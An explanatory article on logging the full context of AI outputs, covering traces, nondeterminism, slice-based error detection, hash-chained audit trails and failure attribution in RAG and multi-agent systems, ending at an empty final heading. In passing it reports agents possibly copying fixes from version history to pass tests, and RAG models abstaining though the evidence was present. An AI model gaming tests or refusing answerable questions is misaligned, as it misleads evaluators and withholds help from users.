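# Logging the full context of AI outputs to detect systematic errors early

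## What a full-context log records and why some errors show only across cases

A full-context log records the final text of one automated output along with the input, any data the system retrieved, the intermediate steps, and the versions and settings in use at the time. A company that runs a product on a language model (a program that generates text from text) can keep such a record for every answer. Staff can then work out, after a complaint, why the system gave a particular answer. They can also compare thousands of answers to look for recurring errors, ideally before those errors have reached many people.

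AI systems need full-context logging even if they were tested before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They point out that tests mostly run in controlled settings, which cannot account for the variety of real use, and that a model may behave differently when given the same input again. They also list logging across distributed infrastructure as an open difficulty.

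### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a furniture retailer's website has an assistant that consists of a language model, a search engine over the company's help pages, and a tool that looks up orders. A customer asks the assistant whether she can still return a sofa. A full-context log of her request would hold the following.

| Part | What the log keeps | In the invented request |
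|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message, the time, a conversation identifier | A question about returning a sofa, 2 October |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions to the model, with their version | Support prompt, version 14 |
| Search query | The words the model sent to the search engine | "sofa return period" |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier, version and relevance score of each page | Returns page, version of 3 March, score 0.91; delivery page, version of 10 June, score 0.64 |
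| Tool call and result | What the model asked the tool for, and what came back | Order lookup: sofa delivered 35 days ago |
| Output | The full text the customer saw | No, the 30-day return period has ended |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, and settings such as temperature | Model name with its release date; temperature 0.2 |
| Checks | Which filters ran, and their results | Two filters ran, neither objected |

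The linked, time-ordered steps of one request are its trace. The readable part of the trace (messages, reasoning where available, tool calls and tool results) is the transcript. In *TrajectoryDB*, Zheng and Yang (2026) propose a database built around such records and describe them as a hierarchy. Messages belong to a step, which is one request to the model and what the program then does with the response. Steps belong to a turn, and turns belong to a session. The identifiers that link these levels are easy to neglect. In the production system they examined, hours or days could pass between two requests in the same piece of work. Without a session identifier, somebody has to guess from the content which records belong together.

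Recording versions is just as important. tianpan.co's *Why Your Application Logs Can't Reconstruct an AI Decision* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, proposes a minimal record with seven parts, similar to the table above, in which every reference to a prompt, search index or model points to one fixed version. An entry that names only "the support prompt" is of little use six months later if the prompt has been edited twenty times since.

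Common practice falls short of this by default. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets shared formats for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which the project still marks as in development, have fields for most of what the table lists, including separate fields for the model that the program requested and the model that actually responded. But software that follows the conventions should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the operator opts in, because they are large and often sensitive. For production systems with much traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. Retrieved documents are opt-in as well, and the minimum entry for a document is an identifier and a relevance score. A version is not part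 of that minimum. The retailer could switch on every field and still be unable to tell the March returns page from its successor, unless the page's identifier happens to change with each edit. (Whether somebody could later alter the record unnoticed is a separate problem, which tamper-evident storage addresses.)

### What the final text leaves out

Suppose the retailer extended its return period to 60 days in September, so the answer to the sofa customer is wrong. Several faults could have produced it. The search engine may have served an old copy of the returns page, or it may have served the new copy and the model misread it. An outdated line in the system prompt may have overridden a correct page, or the search may have found nothing and the model made up a plausible number. Each fault needs a different repair, but the customer sees the same sentence in every case, so only a record of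 the intermediate steps can show which fault occurred.

tianpan.co describes a similar situation. Somebody updates a company's pricing documents but overlooks one section on an unusual case, and three weeks later the support assistant is giving confident, grammatical, wrong answers to the customers whose questions lead to that section. The ordinary application log contains timestamps, response times and success codes, all of them normal. Tests of AI agents (models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results) run into the same difficulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that an agent which passes a bug-fixing test may have worked out the fix or copied it from the project's version history. The pass mark is identical. They add that reconstructing exactly what an agent had in front of it can be hard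 even with logs, since the instructions come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider.

Asking the assistant the customer's question again is an unreliable substitute for the log. By then, somebody has often corrected the page, edited the prompt or moved to a newer model. Even if none of these has changed, the assistant may give a different answer.

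*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, measured how much a model's output varies across identical requests. The laboratory gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same short request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), was zero, so the model always took the most likely one. In theory, every run should then produce the same text. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and further differences followed.

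The cause lies outside the request. A server processes requests in batches, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and occasionally the difference is enough to make another token the most likely. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. A company that rents a model from a provider usually cannot use this method, and it cannot log how busy the provider's servers were.

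Agents make the problem worse because each step affects later ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a run as a context followed by alternating model responses and tool replies, each influenced by everything before it. One changed word in a search query can bring up a different page and lead to a different answer. In long runs, many agents also replace their older messages with a summary to save space, a complication that Zheng and Yang discuss. If the summary drops a rule that the agent then breaks, nobody can find the cause unless the log still holds the original messages.

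A re-run can still test a suspected cause, though it does not show what happened on 2 October. Using the logged input, the retailer's staff can swap the March page for the current one, run the request several times with each page, and see whether the answers change.

### One case and many cases

Reconstructing the sofa answer shows what went wrong for one customer, but not how many others, if any, received the same wrong answer. A systematic error is one that recurs under identifiable conditions because of a shared cause. A single log entry seldom establishes that an error is systematic, because something like a misread page might have happened only once.

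To find recurring errors, analysts divide the cases into slices, which are subsets that share a logged property, such as a document version, a model version or a language. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that recognises toxic comments in general but does poorly on comments about one demographic group. Its overall score can still look fine. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for comparing language models, also notes that an average can hide stark differences between subgroups. It traces the automatic search for weak subgroups to work by Chung and colleagues in 2018.

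*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes signals in a single message, in a whole transcript, and in a population of transcripts. Some questions can be answered only from a population, such as whether returns questions go wrong more often than delivery questions. However, a high error rate among answers that used the returns page does not show that the page is at fault, because questions about returns may be harder. Staff need to compare error rates to find which group of answers has more errors, and then read individual records to find the cause.

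All of this depends on what the company decided to log months earlier. If the document version was not logged, nobody can pick out the answers that used the March version, however many answers the company has kept.

Detection delay is the time between the start of an error and its discovery, or the number of cases affected in that time. The number of cases is usually more informative, since a week's delay can affect far more cases in a service with 50,000 users than in one with 50.

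### The outdated page in numbers

The following example and its figures are invented. A retailer's assistant gives 10,000 answers a week, each to a different person, and normally 2% are wrong. Then one help page goes out of date. That week, 500 answers use the page, and 30% of those, or 150, are wrong. Of the other 9,500, 2%, or 190, are wrong. The total is 340 wrong answers, so the overall error rate has risen from 2% to 3.4%.

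A quality team that checks 200 random answers a week should now expect about 7 errors (6.8) instead of the previous 4. If it instead checks 20 answers that used the page, it should expect 6 errors, compared with 0.4 if nothing were wrong with the page. We can use the binomial distribution to work out how strong each piece of evidence is. If each of n answers is independently wrong with probability p, the chance of exactly k errors is C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n.

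| Weekly check | Errors expected: page in order | Errors expected: page outdated | Raise an alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the outdated page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random answers | 4 | 6.8 | 8 or more errors | 4.9% | 37% |
| 20 answers that used the page | 0.4 | 6 | 3 or more errors | 0.7% | 96% |

The small sample gives far better evidence than the random sample with a tenth of the reading. If nothing has changed, the random sample will contain seven or more errors about 11% of the time, so seven errors would not be surprising. The small sample would contain six or more errors by chance about one time in 500,000. To get equally reliable evidence from random answers alone, the team would have to read roughly 2,300 every week.

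Each week of delay means that 150 more people get a wrong answer about the subject of that page. About 10 of them would have got a wrong answer anyway, so the outdated page accounts for 140. With the random check and an independent sample at the end of each week, the first alarm comes after 2.7 weeks on average, when about 400 people have had a wrong answer. With the targeted check, it comes after just over one week, when about 155 people have.

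The random sample is more useful than the table suggests if the log records document versions. Among 200 random answers, about 10 will have used the outdated page, and on average 3 of those will be wrong. A reviewer who sorts the week's 7 errors by page will then see that nearly half came from the outdated page, which was used in only a twentieth of the answers. The 7 errors would look unrelated if the log didn't record the page.

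A company can run these checks only on the records it keeps. tianpan.co suggests that busy services keep full records only for a random sample and for every flagged request. Answers from an outdated page raise no flag, so a retailer that keeps a random 2% would hold about 10 records a week that used the page, too few for even the small check. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important groups, such as conversations about a mental health crisis, and the same reasoning applies to deciding which records to keep.

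A reviewer who compares the answer with the page the assistant retrieved will mark it correct, because the answer repeats the page accurately. To catch the error, the reviewer has to compare the answer with the current policy.

### The price of searching many slices

The check on 20 answers assumed that somebody already suspected the right page. Usually nobody does, and the team has to search. If it tests 1,000 slices, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about 10 false alarms even if every page is correct. An outdated page would then be one of about 11 alarms. The number of slices can also be much larger, since 1,000 pages, five languages and two model versions make 10,000 combinations.

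If the team raises an alarm only at 6 errors out of 20, it gets almost no false alarms across 1,000 pages, but its chance of catching the outdated page drops from 96% to 58%. A second round of checks works better here. With the rule of 3 errors, the first round flags about 7 sound pages and the outdated one. The team then draws 20 fresh answers for each of these 8 pages and applies the same rule again. This second round requires 160 extra answers and leaves 0.05 false alarms on average, and the outdated page is flagged in both rounds 93% of the time.

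The first round takes the most work. Twenty answers for each of 1,000 pages means 20,000 judgements, twice the number of answers the assistant produces in a week. Scanners, which are automated searches of the logs, do the checking at that scale. They include LLM judges, language models that label answers according to a written rubric. Zhang and colleagues tried to save labour in another way, by having an algorithm choose which errors a person should look at next. In a toxicity task where the researchers already knew the slices, the best algorithms came close to full accuracy on several of them with 2–10% of the labels.

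*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests such a search on real errors from Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered 102 of 160 questions about linked tables correctly. The paper's procedure, JANUS, takes a fixed list of yes/no properties of the questions and compares error rates with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes/no labels at random to see how large a difference arises by chance. A property that beats the shuffled versions is confirmed only if it also shows a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out questions. The model failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long chains and so had more or less the same source.

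Repantis and colleagues also ran the search on data in which they had scrambled the errors, so any pattern it found was false. In the setting with 41 candidate properties, JANUS found at least one pattern in 23% of runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction from 1995 that tightens the threshold as the number of tests grows, did so in 4.6%. The second check on held-back questions cut these figures to 8.5% and 1.4%.

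However, finding nothing in a small search is weak evidence that there is no systematic error. In simulations with the same sample sizes (115 to 160 questions), JANUS confirmed a planted difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It succeeded in about 80% of runs only when the difference was 36 to 47 points, depending on the setting. The retailer's gap of 28 points would be easier to detect, because the simulations used a normal error rate of 40%, and chance variation is much larger at that rate than at the retailer's 2%. Both would probably miss a gap of 3 points on a rarely used page.

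### Early and late signals

Some signs of trouble appear within seconds, such as an empty search result, a tool error, a timeout or a retry. Zheng and Yang list retries, timeouts and error codes among the measurements that can trigger an alert, and simple code can count them without judging any text. A sudden rise in empty searches after an update to the help pages is worth investigating the same day.

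None of these signals would appear in the case of the outdated page, because the search succeeds, the order tool works, and the answer is fluent. Early signals catch failures in which something visibly breaks, and they are imperfect even for agents, which produce many more of these signals. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), researchers trained predictors to watch the visible steps of web-browsing agents and stop runs that were heading for failure. On two sets of tasks, the best predictors caught about 44% of failing runs when the researchers allowed a false-stop rate of up to 20%.

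Late signals are complaints, appeals, refund claims and lawsuits. Unlike an error code, they include the judgement of a person who knows that the answer was wrong, or who at least suffered from it. But that person has to notice the problem first, and the sofa customer has no reason to doubt a clear answer from the shop's own website. If one in fifty of the people with a wrong answer complained (again an invented figure), the retailer would receive three complaints a week about the page, possibly handled by three different employees. In the opening example of tianpan.co, an automated screening tool ranks an applicant low. The applicant can appeal only after hearing of the rejection, and by then the tool has ranked others.

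What the company can do about a complaint depends on the log. If staff trace a wrong answer to the March version of the returns page, they can run a look-back search, which checks the retained logs for earlier instances of the same problem. They can then list everyone who has received an answer based on that version since September and write to them. The search can only cover the retention period, which is how long the company keeps a log before deleting it. If that period is 30 days and the complaint comes 45 days after the answer, the company will already have deleted the record.

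## A proposed audit trail for language-model systems

If a new version of the retailer's support prompt starts causing wrong answers, the request logs can show when that version came into use, but usually not who approved it, which tests it had passed, or whether somebody had knowingly accepted a weakness. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping that history as well, in a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and decisions throughout a system's life, from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents.

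Many organisations already have much of this information, but it is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. Model cards are short documents that describe a model at its release, so they don't record later changes. Tools for tracking training runs record changes over time, but often leave out who approved a change and why.

### What the trail would record

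| Stage | Technical records | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering steps, training settings, test results | Approval of a large training run, exceptions for particular data, release |
| Choosing a base model | Exact version, where it came from, licence limits | Intended and excluded uses, responsible owner |
| Adaptation and testing | Versions of training data, prompts, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety rules; test results and what the tests covered | Permission to use the data, readiness for release, any conditions |
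| Deployment | Which version went live, when and where, with which prompt and settings | Go-live decision, limits such as a pilot in one region, who may change the system or roll it back |
| Operation | Usage, recurring checks, triggered filters, incidents, updates | Who assessed an incident, on what evidence, and what they decided |

A company that rents its model, like the retailer, would start at the second row, because it can only refer to what its provider discloses about pretraining.

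The proposed system has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters sit inside the training program, the deployment system and the live service. Each emitter logs events, such as `ServingConfigChanged` when staff edit the prompt or `RolloutChanged` when the system opens to more users. Every entry includes an event identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. These identifiers let an investigator connect a test in April with a deployment in May.

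The storage layer is append-only. People and programs can add entries but cannot edit or delete old ones, so staff correct a mistake by adding a new entry. The third layer gives auditors tools to list everything that happened to one deployment in order, compare two releases, check whether anybody has altered the stored entries, and export a selection as evidence. Each export can create an entry, so the trail also shows who has looked at what.

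### Why approvals belong in the same record

People write three of the entry types. An approval permits something, such as using a dataset or widening a rollout. A risk waiver allows staff to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons, the systems it covers and the supporting documents.

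Software can then compare decisions with events. Suppose a hospital committee approves an assistant for adult primary care, and two months later a rollout entry shows it running in a children's clinic. Neither entry looks wrong by itself, but together they show that staff either obtained a further approval or went beyond the first one, and a search of the trail will show which. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a rule could require approval before every completed deployment of a high-risk system. A program could check that rule automatically, whereas an approval in an email helps only if somebody knows to look for it.

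Waivers could also help staff find errors sooner, because they record known weak spots. If the committee waived a test of how the assistant handles X-ray findings, the quality team would have a good reason to read extra notes that involve X-rays.

### A cluster of delayed follow-ups

The paper's main example is a hypothetical health system that introduces NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care clinicians. A vendor has fine-tuned it on de-identified visit notes. A committee reviews the test results, approves a limited rollout, and requires clinicians to review and edit every draft. Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of cases in which follow-up of abnormal laboratory or imaging results was delayed. The clinician had used NoteAssist in many of these cases.

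The drafts may have become worse because of a new prompt or model, or the clinicians may have started to trust them too much. Both causes can lead to the same number of harmed patients. In the invented figures below, 1,000 visits a month involve an abnormal result that needs a follow-up.

| Situation | Drafts that omit the follow-up | Omissions that clinicians correct | Final notes without the follow-up |
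|---|---|---|---|
| Before the problem | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Drafts get worse | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Clinicians check less | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The patient safety office would see 30 incomplete notes in both of the bad months. To tell the situations apart, it needs both the draft and the final note for each visit. If the drafts omit more than before, the assistant has changed. If they omit as much as before but clinicians correct 40% of the omissions instead of 80%, the problem is how people use the assistant.

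When the drafts are at fault, the trail helps staff work out whether a prompt change or a model change was responsible. Suppose the entries show that a new prompt went live in every clinic on 3 March, and a new model in half of the clinics on 14 April. A rise in omissions everywhere from 3 March would point to the prompt, while a rise from 14 April only in clinics with the new model would point to the model. If the hospital had changed both everywhere on the same day, the dates would not help, and staff would have to run a sample of logged visits through all four combinations of old and new prompt and model. A match in dates is only a clue, since something else may have changed in the same week, such as a template in the patient record system. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail establishes the order of events but does not show that one caused another.

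The proposal is weakest on over-reliance. The paper says that investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits, and it recommends linking outputs to the decisions that follow from them. But none of the event types it names records that a clinician accepted, edited or overwrote a draft, so the hospital would have to add one. Even then, a low rate of editing is weak evidence of over-reliance, because good drafts need few edits. A more useful figure is how often clinicians corrected the drafts that were wrong. That rate could fall without any individual becoming less careful if the rollout had spread from enthusiastic early users to everybody else. The rollout entries would let staff check for this by comparing the same clinicians before and after the spread.

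Such a record also shows how diligently each clinician works. The paper warns against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, and recommends redacting or aggregating them. Clinic-wide figures would often be enough to detect over-reliance.

In this scenario, the trail would speed up the investigation of the cluster more than its discovery. The patient safety office found the cluster after several months, through incident reports and chart reviews. At the invented rates, each month of delay means 20 more incomplete notes. The proposal includes monitoring jobs that compare notes with a checklist, and a check for missing follow-ups might have raised an alarm within weeks. But someone would have to think of that check and design it, since the trail only stores its results.

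The delay is similar in the paper's other scenario, where a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage and the complaint reaches the risk team months after the assistant's launch. The trail would supply the model version, prompt, settings, approvals and any emergency fixes, but the bank would still have to read the request logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got this advice.

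### A chain of three entries

All of this assumes that nobody has rewritten the entries. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that ordinary application logs sit on machines that somebody controls, so that person can edit them unnoticed. (The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but does not use the word "tamper-proof".)

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The function in the paper's software, SHA-256, produces strings of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Each entry's hash covers the new event together with the previous entry's hash:

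hash₁ = SHA-256(start value, event₁)
hash₂ = SHA-256(hash₁, event₂)
hash₃ = SHA-256(hash₂, event₃)

The software uses the word GENESIS as the start value. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the hospital's trail might look like this.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March: committee approves prompt 8 | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | 3 March: prompt 8 goes live in all clinics | a41f | 7c09 |
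| 3 | 20 May: safety office opens an incident | 7c09 | e2d6 |

Suppose an employee changes the date in entry 2 to 3 May, so that the prompt seems to have arrived after most of the delays. An auditor's program recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets b853, which does not match the stored 7c09. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with b853, entry 2 passes, but the check fails at entry 3 because entry 3 still contains 7c09 as the previous hash.

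The employee can also rewrite entry 3, giving it b853 as its previous hash and a new hash of its own, say 19fa. The chain is then consistent, so the check passes. Anyone who can write to the entire file can do this, because calculating the hashes requires no secret. The only remaining evidence is that the chain used to end in e2d6 and now ends in 19fa. If the hospital sent e2d6 to an outside party on 20 May, comparing it with the current final hash exposes the change.

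Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services and a ledger run by a neutral party for this purpose. The hospital only has to submit the latest hash, because that hash depends on every earlier entry. Entries written after the last submitted hash can still be changed without detection, so a hospital that submits one each night leaves up to a day's entries exposed.

Replaying a plain chain can reveal entries missing from the beginning or the middle, but not from the end. If the employee deletes entry 3, the last one, entries 1 and 2 still pass every check. The paper states that a replay can also confirm that nobody has truncated the trail, but for a plain chain this is true only if the auditor knows from another source how many entries there should be or what the last hash was.

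Digital signatures add a secret key to the process. The Help Net Security article, whose author is building a product of this kind, recommends signing every action of an AI agent with a key that the agent does not hold, and storing the signed receipts where the agent cannot reach them. This protects the records from the agent and employees without the key. An organisation that holds its own key could still rewrite the chain and sign it again.

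None of these measures helps with an event that nobody logged, or with an entry that was false from the start. An engineer might edit the prompt directly on the server, bypassing the emitter, or wrongly enter 3 May as the original date. The chain would preserve the false date just as it would a true one. Snowflake, a company that sells storage for agent records, reports that teams often keep only a sample of these records or drop some to save money. A chain built from the remaining records will still pass every check.

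Request logs can expose some of these gaps. If the hospital logs the instructions sent to the model with each request, the records from 3 March will contain the text of prompt 8, regardless of what anyone wrote in the trail.

### What the software demonstrates

The proposal comes with a small Python library that implements part of the design. One component attaches to a widely used training program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and records the settings and results of each training run. Another runs in a web service and records requests. A command-line tool prompts a manager for the details of an approval, waiver or attestation and writes them to the same file. A checking program replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The library shows that training runs, human decisions and live requests can share one record with few changes to existing code.

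The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements of response time, storage or staff effort. The hashes themselves need little space. The retailer's 10,000 answers a week would produce 20,000 entries, one for each request and one for each response. At two 64-character hashes per entry, that is about 2.6 megabytes a week. Sharing a chain between servers is harder, because each entry needs the hash of the one before it and the servers therefore have to take turns writing. The paper leaves coordination between many writers at scale to future work. The software also has no access controls or encryption, which a hospital would need.

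The library may be harder to install on other systems, because it uses attachment points that its chosen frameworks already offer. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes instrumenting a framework as finding suitable attachment points, mapping the framework's operations to standard fields, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. This work takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and the project is testing whether AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

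The scenarios only illustrate how the trail might be used, and no hospital or bank has tested it. It is not known whether the trail would help investigators find causes faster, whether auditors would use it, or whether staff would behave differently if they knew it existed. The paper calls for studies of how people use such records and for field experiments on behaviour.

### How it compares with OpenTelemetry

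For each request, the library records the web address path, the response time, and hashes of the request and response. It can also add a short preview of the text. Staff can use a hash to check that a copy of a draft stored elsewhere is unaltered, but they cannot recover the draft from the hash. The trail alone therefore cannot show that a draft lacked a follow-up. The authors chose this design for privacy and scale, and suggest that entries point to fuller logs with stricter access.

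OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover what such a fuller log could contain.

| Subject | Audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Hashes, a redacted summary, a pointer to a fuller log | Full text, if the operator opts in |
| Model and settings | An entry when somebody changes them | Model, temperature and length limit with each call |
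| Search | Search configuration | Query and retrieved documents, if the operator opts in |
| Tool calls | Tool configuration | Tool name and call identifier; arguments and results if the operator opts in |
| Approvals and waivers | Separate entries | No field |
| Link to the previous entry's hash | In every entry | No field |

Companies often run tools through their own code, and automatic logging may miss those calls. OpenTelemetry therefore encourages developers to add the missing records by hand. If the retailer's developers forget to do this for the order lookup, the trace will lack the step that found the delivery date.

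The two kinds of record work best when they share identifiers. If every request includes its deployment's identifier, an investigator can start from one incomplete note, open its trace, read the draft and the instructions, and look up who approved those instructions and on what evidence. The investigator can also start from a prompt change, find every draft written under the new prompt, and compare their error rate with that of earlier drafts.

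OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) declared the project as a whole ready for widespread production use in May 2026, but these conventions have not reached that stage. The project moved them to a separate repository in June, and Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found no official release there as of 21 August.

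According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Existing software should keep using the old format unless the operator chooses the new one, so two services in the same company may use different names for the same thing. *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, a developer's blog post (Fngi, 2026), warns that a dashboard that filters by one name can miss part of the data after an update, without any error message. Similarly, staff who search past logs only for the new name will miss affected customers whose records use the old one.

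## Experiments on locating the faulty step in retrieval and multi-agent systems

Even with the full record of a wrong answer, somebody still has to find the step that caused it. Researchers have measured how well this can be done in two kinds of system. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a model, as the retailer's assistant does with its help pages. In a multi-agent system, agents with different roles, such as a planner and a web browser, exchange messages while working on one task, so there may be dozens of steps to check.

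### Missing evidence and misused evidence

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, either the search failed to find the necessary evidence or the model had the evidence and misused it. To separate these cases, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies the retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

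Staff can run this test on ordinary logged requests because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. However, a sufficient text can still be wrong. For example, the retailer's outdated returns page would pass because it answers the question clearly.

The researchers labelled 115 deliberately difficult cases by hand and compared several automatic labellers with the human labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched the human labels in 93% of cases when given instructions and one worked example, and in 87% without the example. A simple program that searched the text for the known correct answer matched them in 81%.

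Of the 115 cases, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. The table converts the paper's percentages for four 2024 models into numbers of cases.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 28 | 19 |
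| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 29 | 18 |

Without sufficient context, the models in the study gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining in 15–40% of cases. The main cause of error differed between models. Claude lacked the evidence for 19 of its 21 wrong answers, so improving the search would have been the obvious fix. Gemma gave almost as many wrong answers with the evidence as without it, and would still have been wrong about a quarter of the time with a perfect search.

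With Gemini's figures, the four combinations suggest these repairs.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context sufficient | 53 cases. No repair. Staff can keep the case as a test for later versions. | 9 cases. Check first whether the document itself is wrong. If it is correct, change the prompt, the model or the amount of text the model receives. |
| Context insufficient | 5 cases. The model guessed or relied on its training. Add the missing document before the facts change. | 21 cases. Repair the search or add the document, and have the assistant decline such questions until then. |

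The table leaves out abstentions. The company should want the system to abstain when it lacks evidence, although many such abstentions on one subject point to a gap in the documents. Abstaining despite sufficient evidence is an error that may call for a less cautious prompt.

An assistant that declined whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, the leading models were right in 35–62% of such cases. Some were yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the model knew the answer from training, or the text supplied the one piece of information it lacked. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence. This raised the share of correct answers, among the answers given, by 2–10%. Fine-tuning was less successful. They trained a small Mistral model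 on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases that lacked evidence. On one question set, its abstentions fell from 12% to 2% and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.

### Declining when the answer was there

Work from 2026 focuses more on the opposite error. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models sometimes abstain although the text contains the answer, with Claude showing the strongest tendency among those it tested. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) used logged search results to sort failures into retrieval errors, model errors and mistakes by the automated grader. In its pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions even though the search had found the answer, a pattern that the product's overall score did not show.

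*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how an instruction can produce such failures. The researchers told a model to answer only from the retrieved text. When they gave it three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. When they gave it no passages and allowed it to use its own knowledge, it answered 84% of the questions correctly, about six points more than with the passages the search normally returned. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory but declined to when the search returned nothing useful. Staff need both the passages and the system prompt to diagnose this, because the search failed and the prompt then stopped the model from answering from memory.

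Asking a model to abstain is not a reliable safeguard either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages. The instruction to abstain failed when the passage was misleading. These studies use different questions and scoring from the 2024 work, so they do not show whether newer models misuse evidence less often.

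### Searching the log of a multi-agent system

In a multi-agent system, an error can pass through many agents before it reaches the answer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) coined the term "automated failure attribution" for using a language model to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. They built the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each log. Logs average about 9 steps for automatically generated systems and about 29 for hand-built ones.

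A decisive error is one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the run that results from replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one. The action is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several actions qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. Suppose a browsing agent copies a figure from the wrong table at step 4 and a writing agent misspells a name at step 6. Correcting the spelling would still leave the answer wrong, so the decisive error is at step 4.

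The researchers tried three ways of searching a log. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step method, it reads the steps in order and stops at the first error it judges decisive. In binary search, the model chooses the half of the log that contains the error and repeats this on that half until one step is left, which takes about five rounds for 29 steps. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when it did not know the task's correct answer.

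| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Binary search | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

Reading the whole log was clearly better for finding the agent, perhaps because the log shows what each agent was supposed to contribute, but it was the worst method for finding the step. Averaged over all settings, including those in which GPT-4o had the correct answer, the best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

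### How much a fuller log helps

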